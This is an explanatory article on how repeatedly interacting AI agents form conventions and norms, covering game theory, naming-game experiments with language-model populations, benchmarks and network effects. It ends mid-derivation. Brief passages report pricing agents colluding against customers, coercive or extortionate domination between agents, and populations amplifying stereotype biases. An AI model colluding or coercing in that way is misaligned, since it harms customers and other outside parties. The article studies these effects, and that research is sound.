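# Cooperation and norm formation among repeatedly interacting AI agents

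## What do conventions, norms and domination mean among AI agents?

Research on cooperation and norm formation among AI agents studies programs that interact repeatedly and the lasting patterns of behaviour that result. It takes its models from game theory and much of its vocabulary from the philosophy of social rules. An agent here is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes. It is usually either a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward, or a language model acting over many rounds. The subject has grown with the deployment of such agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from systems that serve a single user towards systems that deal with one another, often with partly conflicting interests.

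*Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two sidewalk delivery robots came face to face beside a police incident in Hollywood in April 2026 and stopped for about half a minute before one backed out. A single standoff establishes nothing, but suppose two delivery agents, A and B, work the same street from opposite ends and meet every day in a passage just wide enough for both.

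Two agents that repeatedly meet on a street may, after a few weeks, each keep to their own right and expect the other to do the same. This is a convention, a shared way of acting that everyone expects and follows, even though another way would have worked as well. If other agents on the street begin to refuse passage to any agent that cuts across, keeping right has also become a norm, a shared standard of behaviour whose breach other agents disapprove of or punish.

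Cooperation raises a different problem. Each agent could stop to scan the passage and warn the other about obstructions, which takes the sender time and helps only the receiver. The two cooperate when both make that effort and both end up better off. On some days, a parked van leaves room for only one agent. If A never gives way, B may learn to reverse whenever A appears. Traffic still moves without collisions, but A dominates B. Domination is a lasting pattern in which one agent or group sets the terms or takes the larger share because the others have adapted to its behavior.

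### Two payoff tables

Keeping right or left is a coordination game, one in which players gain by making matching choices. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. If B keeps right, A earns 1 by keeping right and 0 by keeping left, so keeping right is A's best response. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here "both right" and "both left" are equilibria, and the payoffs in the table don't favour either one, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will keep right with probability *p*, keeping right earns A *p* on average and keeping left earns 1 − *p*, so keeping right is better when *p* is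 above one half.

The obstruction warnings have a different structure. Suppose a trip without warnings gives each agent a payoff of 1, a warning adds 2 to the receiver's payoff, and scanning subtracts 1 from the sender's. Sending a warning is then cooperating, and withholding it is defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

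This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is A's best response either way, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single meeting, although it gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 2. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Repetition can change an agent's best choice if future meetings matter enough to it, because an agent that defects today may not receive a warning tomorrow.

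Such tables are useful for specifying exactly what problem a group of agents faces, but they are poor predictors of what deployed agents will do. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that the classic games probably appear in language models' training text, and that rewording a game without changing its payoffs can change the models' choices.

### Lewis on conventions, Bicchieri on norms

The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as arbitrary, self-perpetuating solutions to recurring coordination problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R is a convention in a population when:

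1. everyone conforms to R;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone ranks the possible outcomes in roughly the same way;
4. everyone prefers full conformity to R, provided that at most one member would otherwise deviate;
5. everyone would have the same preference about some rival regularity R′, which nobody can follow together with R.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Equilibrium requires only that A gain nothing by deviating, but the fourth clause also requires that A be worse off if B deviates. The fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions. Lewis later loosened "everyone" to "almost everyone".

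Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for people, and even more so for delivery robots, and critics have attacked it. Tyler Burge attacked a related assumption, that participants in a convention know of an alternative to it. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one, and argued that the language is still conventional. Work on AI agents tends to use a less demanding definition. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defines a convention as the outcome everyone expects when two or more equivalent actions are available. The convention is emergent if it arises from purely local incentives, with no central institution to impose it.

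In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) also uses expectations, but divides them into two kinds. She calls a rule a social norm when enough members of a population know it and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some members also need the prospect of reward or punishment. A convention requires only the empirical expectation, because in a coordination game it is in people's own interest to follow a rule they expect others to follow. For example, a trader who ignores the hand signals used on an exchange floor loses a sale but isn't blamed for ignoring them.

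Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show in what someone would do if circumstances changed. Researchers can test for these dispositions in software at least as easily as in people, by changing what agent B does and checking whether agent A's behaviour changes in response.

Lewis and Bicchieri disagree about where norms come from. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms on their own. He reasoned that each member sees that the others expect and prefer conformity, and that conforming serves the member's own preferences too, so each member ought to conform and can expect reproach for not doing so. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could maintain a Lewis convention without ever enforcing it. Bicchieri agrees that conventions can become norms, especially where a breach harms third parties, as reckless driving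 does. But a social norm in her sense addresses a conflict of interest, which a coordination game need not contain, and it works by changing the game people think they are playing.

Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, a norm of sending warnings takes hold, and defecting on a cooperator now carries a loss of 2.5, whether from punishment or from the agent's own aversion to breaking the norm. The payoff for doing so falls from 3 to 0.5. Cooperation becomes the best response to cooperation (2 against 0.5), while defection remains the best response to defection (1 against 0). The dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria, and everybody does better in the cooperative one. An agent bound by the norm still has to guess whether its partner is bound too. If the chance of that is *p*, and unbound partners always defect, cooperating earns 2*p* and defecting earns 1 − 0.5*p*,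 so cooperating is better once *p* exceeds 0.4. Below that, even agents bound by the norm do better by defecting. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) notes that this dependence on what others do distinguishes social norms from moral ones. "Nobody else pays" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but a similar excuse would not justify an atrocity.

The two accounts also differ in that a social norm can exist while nobody follows it, but a convention cannot. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would then have to repay. They avoided every situation in which the norm of reciprocity applied, which showed that it still had force.

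Two recent proposals adapt these definitions to machines. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue that definitions built on human psychology will miss norms that machines sustain by other means. Their definition instead requires a regularity in behaviour, several possible regularities that similar groups could have reached, and "social maintenance". Social maintenance means that the agents can affect one another, act as if something is at stake for them, and can raise or lower that stake for each other. The definition can be tested by removing the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes and checking whether the regularity survives. It is also broad. Merely keeping to the right would qualify, because a mismatch leaves both agents worse off, even though blocking another agent's way hardly expresses disapproval.

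Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) distinguish conventions from norms more sharply in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define a convention as a pattern that agents reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and call a behaviour normative when a society-wide conventional pattern of approval and disapproval supports it. Matching thread sizes on nuts and bolts are therefore a convention but not a norm. Skilful woodworking is normative because it earns approval, but it is not a convention, since it persists largely because the joints hold. They suggest that disapproval among machines might involve restricting data, computing power or network access.

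### Four ways history acts

When the payoffs for right and left are equal, agents have to choose between them based on the past. An agent's interaction history is the record of past actions and payoffs that it can use to choose its next action. For a language model, the most direct place for this record is its context, the text it receives as input. In-context learning means adapting to this record within an episode, without any change to the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention by an imagined edit to such a record, in which "duck duck duck" replaces "hello" in every remembered case where someone answered a greeting that way. If the agent now says "duck duck duck", precedent was driving its behaviour. Anyone who controls a language-model agent's memory file can actually make this edit.

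Weight learning is adaptation across episodes by training, which changes the parameters. Its effects outlast any one conversation, and deleting the record does not remove them. It also makes it harder to tell where a pattern came from. Human text has already shaped a language model's weights, so even before it interacts with another agent, the model may act as though agreeing with others matters. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated stake, in contrast to one that the prompt supplies, such as an instruction to maximise points.

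Past interactions can also shape a convention through selection, even if no agent learns. In a fleet where 60% of units keep right, 40% keep left, and units meet at random, right-keepers pass successfully in 60% of their meetings and left-keepers in 40%. If the operator builds the next fleet by copying units in proportion to their successful passages, right-keepers and left-keepers are copied in the ratio of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so right-keepers make up about 69% of the new fleet.

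Finally, the current state of the population preserves a convention even if no agent remembers how it arose. If a new agent with no memory of the street joins a population in which nine in ten keep right, it earns an average of 0.9 per meeting by keeping right and 0.1 by keeping left. Physical objects can also preserve conventions. Leibo and colleagues observe that people measure in centimetres partly because their rulers and earlier measurements are in centimetres.

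### Agreement, mutual benefit and fairness

Agreement means that the agents follow a pattern each of them expects. Mutual benefit means that every party does better than it would without the pattern. Fairness, in the simple sense used here, means that the parties receive equal shares. A population can have any one of these without the other two.

Footbinding in China, as Bicchieri describes it, had agreement without benefit or fairness. It spread to all but the lowest classes because families that refused faced ostracism and others thought their daughters unfit to marry, and the girls bore the injury. Warnings can produce benefit without agreement or fairness. Suppose A sends one on a random 60% of trips and B on a random 90%, with no shared expectation about when. A averages 1 + 1.8 − 0.6 = 2.2 and B averages 1 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so both earn more than the 1 they would get without warnings,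 but unequally. If A insists on the right and B on the left, each earns 0, which is fair but involves neither agreement nor benefit.

Domination usually combines agreement with some mutual benefit, which is why it can last. In the parked van example, suppose going first is worth 2, giving way is worth 1, and a standoff is worth 0, whether both agents push forward or both hang back. If A always goes first, A earns 2 and B earns 1. B's best response to an agent that never yields is to yield, and this lopsided arrangement can still be a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the equivalent arithmetic for two diners who prefer different restaurants. If each agent randomises independently in the equilibrium way, both average only 2/3, so B does worse under this form of equality than under A's domination. A shared coin toss or taking turns would give each an average of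 1.5. Both arrangements are fair and efficient, but B cannot bring about either one alone while A insists on going first.

Whether such a pattern forms therefore depends on both agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists coerciveness (the ability to use threats effectively) and exploitability (how easily others can take advantage of an agent) as separate properties to measure. The pattern in the van case can arise without a threat if one agent adapts and the other does not. In extortion, one agent goes further and makes cooperation its partner's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains.

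Even an equal and mutually beneficial agreement may be bad for everyone else. Two sellers whose pricing agents learn to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Cooperation among agents that harms outsiders is collusion. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the components of a system does not guarantee a good result for the whole, so the assessment has to include the wider system and the people it serves.

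## How does a population settle on one convention?

If nine in ten agents on a street already keep right, a new agent can easily see that it should do the same. It is harder to explain how that majority formed, since no agent could announce a rule or see the whole population. Researchers usually study this problem with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same word for the same thing.

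### The naming game

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, analysed a minimal version of the game. Each agent keeps a list of words for one object, and every list starts empty. The game then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two agents at random, one as speaker and one as listener.
2. The speaker proposes a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
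3. If the word is on the listener's list, the meeting is a match, and both agents delete all their other words.
4. If it is not, the meeting is a mismatch, and the listener adds the word to its list.

Suppose four delivery agents need a word for the narrow passage on their street.

| Meeting | Proposal | Match? | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B: "gap" (invented) | no | gap | gap | – | – |
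| 2 | C to D: "lane" (invented) | no | gap | gap | lane | lane |
| 3 | B to C: "gap" | no | gap | gap | lane, gap | lane |
| 4 | D to A: "lane" | no | gap, lane | gap | lane, gap | lane |
| 5 | A to C: "gap" | yes | gap | gap | gap | lane |
| 6 | B to D: "gap" | no | gap | gap | gap | lane, gap |
| 7 | C to D: "gap" | yes | gap | gap | gap | gap |

A mismatch adds a word to an agent's list, while a match deletes words. The two words are tied after meeting 4, and A's random pick in meeting 5 puts "gap" ahead. If A had said "lane", A, C and D would have held only "lane" and B only "gap". "Lane" could still win after meeting 5, because D could speak next and put it back on another agent's list. After meeting 7 every possible meeting is a match, so the lists can no longer change.

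A finite population always reaches agreement if it plays long enough, because from any state there is a nonzero chance that one agent will speak twice in a row to each of the others and use the same word every time. The first proposal adds the word to the listener's list if it was missing, and the second makes both agents delete every other word. For four agents this takes six meetings, and if the speaker holds a single word, any one such sequence has a chance of about one in three million.

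In practice, agents agree much sooner. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. Agents first collect different words, then matches make their lists more alike, and finally one word quickly takes over. When any agent can meet any other, the number of meetings needed grows roughly as *N*^(3/2) for *N* agents. A population four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent.

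### Language models play the game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied populations of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. The agents met in random pairs, and both agents in a pair chose a letter at the same time from a pool of ten. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent both players' choices and the points from its last five meetings, and listed the letters in a new random order every time. It described a game of 100 rounds between two players and did not mention a population.

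An agent that picks a name at random from ten letters matches its partner one time in ten and loses an average of 35 points per meeting. Once everyone agrees, each agent earns 100 points per meeting. Three of the four models (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single letter by about round 15, where a round covers the whole population. The older Llama 2 took longer. Different runs settled on different letters, though some letters won more often than others.

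Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, in a similar number of rounds. Populations choosing from all 26 letters converged too, but this is weak evidence of negotiation because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred the letter A before interacting, and the populations settled on A. Populations also converged in a better test, which used random six-character strings selected so that agents with no memory chose them almost equally often.

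In a simpler trial with two names, Llama 3.1 agents that matched in their first meeting chose the same name again 99.4% of the time, and those that failed to match switched to their partner's name 97.3% of the time. If agents always followed this rule and considered only their latest meeting, the population would never agree, because mismatched partners would swap names and leave the number of agents using each name unchanged. Agreement becomes possible when agents consider several meetings. An agent whose partners used one name in four of its last five meetings can keep using that name after a single mismatch, while a partner that repeatedly encounters the name switches to it.

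### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offered two mundane explanations. They found that the simulation code deletes all other words after a match, and argued that this rule mechanically makes later matches on the same word likely. They also suspected data leakage, meaning that the models' training text already contained the findings the experiment was supposed to produce.

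In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game. A stronger answer comes from later naming games without any such rule, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* and Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. Their agents saw only a record of recent meetings, and many populations still settled on one name.

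The deletion rule also doesn't guarantee quick agreement. De Nobili and colleagues kept the classical lists and deletions but had a language model decide, yes or no, whether the listener accepted a word. They ran 150 agents on Microsoft's phi3 model at a temperature of 0.05, which makes its answers almost deterministic. The average agent accumulated more than 30 words, and the population had still not agreed after 175,000 meetings. This may be partly due to the wording of the prompt, which listed the agent's words and asked whether to add the new one, because "no" is a sensible answer if the word is already there.

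The leakage objection, that agents may agree because they learned in training that players in coordination games do, is harder to dismiss. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each of them ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how play would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted convergence. Disguising the names would probably not help, since models could still recognise the game from its payoffs. A convincing test would need a game that was absent from every model's training data and still worth studying. Barrie and Törnberg add that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

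Flint Ashery and colleagues responded by asking the models whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population. Every model they tested always answered that it faced a single player. With two players, sticking with the first name that succeeds is good advice, and GPT-4.1 had told Barrie and Törnberg that rational players would do that. In a population, it prevents agreement. If A and B stick with "gap" while C and D stick with "lane", only two of the six possible pairs ever match, and with the experiment's payoffs the average meeting earns exactly zero. Since the populations did agree, the agents cannot have been rigidly following the advice the models gave. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that a model reciting a known outcome should keep an established name. But small groups of committed agents could overturn one, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a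 name without any outside pressure.

The reply makes it unlikely that the models were carrying out a memorised plan for the population, but it leaves open how much of their behaviour in each meeting comes from training. A habit of following what most of their recent partners did could be enough to produce agreement, and a model could easily have learned that habit from human text. The agreement would still arise through the meetings, though, and the habit's existence matters more than its origin for predicting what a group of deployed agents will do. A more damaging possibility is that the agents hardly need the meetings because they all favour the same name from the start.

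### The SILICA benchmark

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that this does happen. The paper's benchmark, SILICA, puts groups of agents through five classic experiments and compares their results with published results from human groups. It covers twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The naming game again has 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. A convention counts as formed when the two agents' names match in at least 95% of the last 50 meetings, and a run stops after 3,000 meetings.

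Ten of the twelve models formed conventions, eight of them in every run. Six did so after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the rule can detect one. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of those six, and in all five, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty meetings. With ten names, chance would produce about two matches. The agents began with empty memories, so they could not have learned the name from one another. Anagnou and Salge would not count such agreement as a norm, because agents that arrive independently at the same behaviour are not maintaining it socially.

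Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one, but the transcripts suggested another explanation. Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program had replaced any unreadable answer with the first name on the list. In a control run, each agent therefore saw the names in its own random order, and the program replaced unreadable answers with a random name.

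| | Same order for all agents | Own order for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five fastest models with full records | 50 meetings | 75 to 129 meetings |
| Gemma-2 | 130 meetings | 250 meetings |
| Qwen2.5-7B | agreement in every run | agreement in two of three runs, 14 to 24 times slower |

The five fast models still settled on the same name, so their agents shared a preference for the name itself as well as a response to its position. But allowing for the roughly 50 matching meetings the detection rule needs, their agents now disagreed for about 25 to 79 meetings, or about two to seven per agent, before settling. Agents running R1-Distill, the only model trained specifically for reasoning, agreed as quickly as before, but on the letter E instead of A.

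Bin Tareaf also ran the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 meetings, between two and 28 times as long as the language models in the control. This ratio is somewhat doubtful, because *N*^(3/2) is about 118 for 24 agents, and 2,076 is much higher, even though the formula omits a constant factor. Flint Ashery and colleagues had also found that the classical model matched their own agents well. The two studies may have implemented the classical model slightly differently. The slowdown within each language model is better evidence because it does not depend on the classical baseline.

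Agreement alone is poor evidence of negotiation, since agents that share a preference and a list can agree from their first meeting. The control also shows that agents negotiate once the list no longer helps, which is evidence against pure recall. The control is less informative about the original experiment, where Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for every agent and used larger models.

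It remains unclear whether the models draw on descriptions of such experiments in their training data. Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not predict their behaviour, which is some evidence against leakage. However, the agents still formed conventions in a version of the game that rewarded mismatches. Agents that followed their payoffs should have stopped matching, although Bin Tareaf counts the result as a sign of robustness. Either recall of those descriptions or a strong shared preference for one name could explain why the agents kept matching.

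In other parts of the benchmark, such results sometimes depended on how the prompt presented information. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Describing the agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 agents from forming a convention, which they had done in 90% of runs. But Bin Tareaf found significant effects in only 8 of 71 comparisons that reformatted the information without changing its content, against 56 of 111 that changed the content.

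The agents resembled people mainly at the start of a game. When groups of four could contribute to a shared pool, eight of eleven models contributed close to human levels in the first round, but none did in the last. No model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. Being able to pay to punish others raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. When Bin Tareaf offered agents various shares of a sum and paid them 40 points for refusing, only R1-Distill reliably refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

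SILICA also tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established name. In one run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents out of 24 converted the other 18 within 162 meetings. Bin Tareaf could estimate the share of committed agents needed to do this for seven models. It was 20% for two of them and 30% or more for the other five, compared with an estimated 21% to 25% in the human experiments.

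### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Deployed agents often deal with a limited set of partners, which slows agreement in the classical game. *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* (Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2006) showed that the number of meetings needed for agreement grows as *N*³ when agents stand in a line and meet only their neighbours, and as *N*² on a square grid. Quadrupling the population therefore multiplies the meetings needed by 64 on the line and 16 on the grid, compared with 8 when any agent can meet any other. Agreement takes longer because neighbourhoods settle on different words, and the regions that share a word then grow slowly by replacing the words of adjacent regions.

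Neighbourhoods of language-model agents can keep different conventions throughout an experiment. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four were more clustered, with longer paths between agents, and an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings and chose among ten letters, and each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings. In 2,000 separate trials, agents with no memory chose the ten letters almost equally often, so a shared preference cannot explain the agreement that emerged in the runs.

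| | Decentralised, memory 2 | Decentralised, memory 10 | Clustered, memory 2 | Clustered, memory 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final share of meetings that match | 99.6% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Meetings until the run settles | 419 | 615 | 926 | 190 |

A run has settled when the number of names in use stops changing much, which can happen while several names survive. Clustered networks of agents with long memories settled fastest, but into local groups that used different names. In both kinds of network, longer memory left more names in use at the end. A high match rate can hide this division, because most meetings are between agents in the same group.

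Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play described the agents' choices well. Under this rule, an agent assumes that future partners will choose each name as often as recent partners did. If a share *b* of remembered partners chose a name, the agent expects to earn 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) points by choosing it. Suppose an agent's partners chose "lane" in five meetings and then, as the population shifted, "gap" in four of the next five and "lane" in the other. With a memory of five meetings, the agent expects 70 points from "gap" and −20 from "lane", so it switches. With a memory of ten, it expects 10 from "gap" and 40 from "lane", so it stays with the old name. Agents that bridged two neighbourhoods did worst because they kept meeting partners with conflicting names, and a memory of five or ten made this worse than a memory of two did.

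Limited contact can also help, but it slowed agreement for three of the four models in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents. To make this practical, it used tables of each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory instead of querying the model at every meeting. For one model, one word pair took twelve times as long when each agent had four neighbours as it did with full mixing, but with 16 neighbours no pair took more than 1.8 times as long.

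The fourth model, Llama 3.1, behaved differently. Its agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two could meet, but they agreed in every run on a sparse network where each had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, the agents again failed to agree, so agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly. The effect is not general, since the same network did not produce agreement on "more" or "less" in populations of 5,000 or above. With GPT-4o, the sparse network reversed which word usually won for two word pairs.

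A network can also change as agents learn, if the system pairs them based on their past behavior. Saab and Abdallah studied this with populations of ten agents and made-up labels. With random partners and no record of what earlier partners had chosen, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. With a record of three or ten meetings, all 90 runs reached full agreement at least once. But when only agents with similar label preferences could meet, Qwen2.5-32B populations never agreed in 126 runs, although every agent had a partner in every round. The same model agreed in all 18 runs under each of the other pairing rules. Similar agents reinforced each other's choices, and the populations split into groups whose preferences differed too much for them to meet.

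Some populations reached agreement and then lost it. Under the pairing rules that did not favour similar partners, Qwen2.5-14B groups with memory agreed at some point in all 72 runs but were still in agreement at the end of only 31. This may be partly because the model gives too much weight to the latest meeting. When four remembered partners had used one label and the most recent partner had used another, it favoured the latest label in 68.6% of tests, compared with 2.7% for Qwen2.5-32B.

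Agents using different labels did not always come to agree, even when they interacted. In mixed groups of Qwen, TinyLlama and Yi agents, eight agents repeatedly settled on one label and two on another. Yi agents adopted a label they had seen from another model in at most 3% of cases, although all-Yi groups usually agreed.

Lasting disagreement is not necessarily a failure when one answer is better than another. Saab and Abdallah had groups of six Qwen2.5-7B agents answer 100 difficult multiple-choice questions while seeing their partners' answers. With random partners, all six agents settled on the same wrong answer in 27.8% of runs and on the right one in 13.8%. Pairing only similar agents reduced agreement on a wrong answer to 18.0% and on the right one to 8.0%, while the average share of correct answers barely changed.

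## Why can a group adopt a convention its members did not favour, and who can overturn it?

A population can settle on one option more often than its members' initial preferences predict, a tendency called collective bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues found this when they limited their naming game to two names, the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. M should therefore have won about 20 of the 40 runs, but it won all of them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, M won 26 of 40 runs.

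### How a small asymmetry grows

The bias comes from how agents respond to their interaction history. The table shows what Llama 3.1 agents chose in their third meeting, depending on what happened in their first two. "M–Q" means that the agent played M and its partner played Q.

| First two meetings | Chance of M | Mirror-image history | Chance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 45.1% |
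| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

If the letters were interchangeable, the two percentages in each row would be equal. They differ most for agents that mismatched twice. An agent that started with M and switched to Q usually went back to M, but one that started with Q and switched to M went back to Q less than half the time. Averaged over the eight histories, the chance of choosing M is 56.3%, and the first row accounts for almost four-fifths of the excess over 50%. The bias then grows, because agents that choose M more often add more Ms to their partners' memories, and those partners then choose M more often too.

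An observer could not have predicted the winner from the second meeting, when agents chose Q slightly more often. The effect also appears without the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the raw version of Llama 3.1, using two random strings that it initially chose about equally often. By the second meeting, it chose one of them 63% of the time.

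### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction amplified a preference for "Mexican" over "American" in Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, and created a preference for "African" over "White" in agents that were individually neutral. It also reversed a preference, since single agents leaned towards "straight" but the groups favoured "gay". With Llama, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more. Models with nearly identical individual preferences could also settle on different words as groups. QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

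The favoured word won more often as groups grew. Above a threshold size, it won every run that reached agreement. The threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

Luck matters less in a large group. Suppose every agent has a 56.3% chance of choosing M. In a group of 24, chance typically moves the share choosing M by about 10 percentage points, enough to outweigh the 6.3-point bias toward M. In a group of 10,000, it typically moves the share by half a point. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement among language models reflects reasoning, systematic bias or chance. In this game, chance often decides the outcome in small groups and bias decides it in large ones. Reasoning can contribute little because both words earn the same reward.

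For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced individual meetings with average flows. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*. With two words and a memory of five meetings, there are 1,365 possible states. The shares change according to

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term represents agents leaving state *k* because a meeting changes their memory. In the second term, *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is the chance that an agent in state *i* meets one in state *j*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that this meeting puts the first agent in state *k*. The shares stop changing when the two terms balance, as they do when every memory contains only one word.

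A consensus is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word has a stable consensus or both words do. When both do, the population's starting point determines which consensus it reaches, and populations that start with empty memories reach the favoured one. For Llama choosing between "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, which explains why large, fully mixed Llama populations never agree on that pair.

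Anagnou and Salge conclude that above the threshold size the outcome is no longer a norm, because their definition requires that similar groups could have settled on something else. Their argument is convincing when only one consensus is stable. When both are stable, a population that started out using the other word would keep using it, so a similar group could hold a different convention, even though no population starting from empty memories reaches it.

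### When agents can see the majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the population one partner at a time. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, instead showed agents the opinions of all the others. Fifty agents running the same model each held one of two opinions. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents received no reward for agreeing.

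Call the opinions A and B, and let *m* be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. Across nine models and 100 opinion pairs, from gun control to pizza versus pasta, almost all the results fitted one rule for the probability that the agent picks A:

*P*(*m*) = (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]) / 2.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning, which is positive when they favour A. The next table shows the results of the rule for β = 2 and two values of *h*.

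| Current support for A | Chance that the next agent picks A, *h* = 0.2 | Chance that the next agent picks A, *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 77% |
| 30% | 31% | 40% |
| 15% | 12% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% | 8% |

Support for A grows whenever the chance of picking A exceeds A's current share. With *h* = 0.3 this is true in every row, so A eventually wins from any starting share. With *h* = 0.2, support for A that starts at 15% falls until it levels off at about 6%. The same agents would choose A 69% of the time if the group were evenly split, but here they maintain a large majority for B.

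The boundary between these two cases follows in three steps.

1. Agents that have just chosen have an average opinion of 2*P*(*m*) − 1 = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The population stops drifting when this equals its current opinion, so *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].
2. On a graph, the left side of this equation is a straight line with slope 1 and the right side is an S-shaped curve. A majority for B can persist only if the two meet at a suitable negative *m*. At the boundary they just touch, so their slopes are equal. The slope of the curve at that point is β(1 − *m*²), and setting it to 1 gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β).
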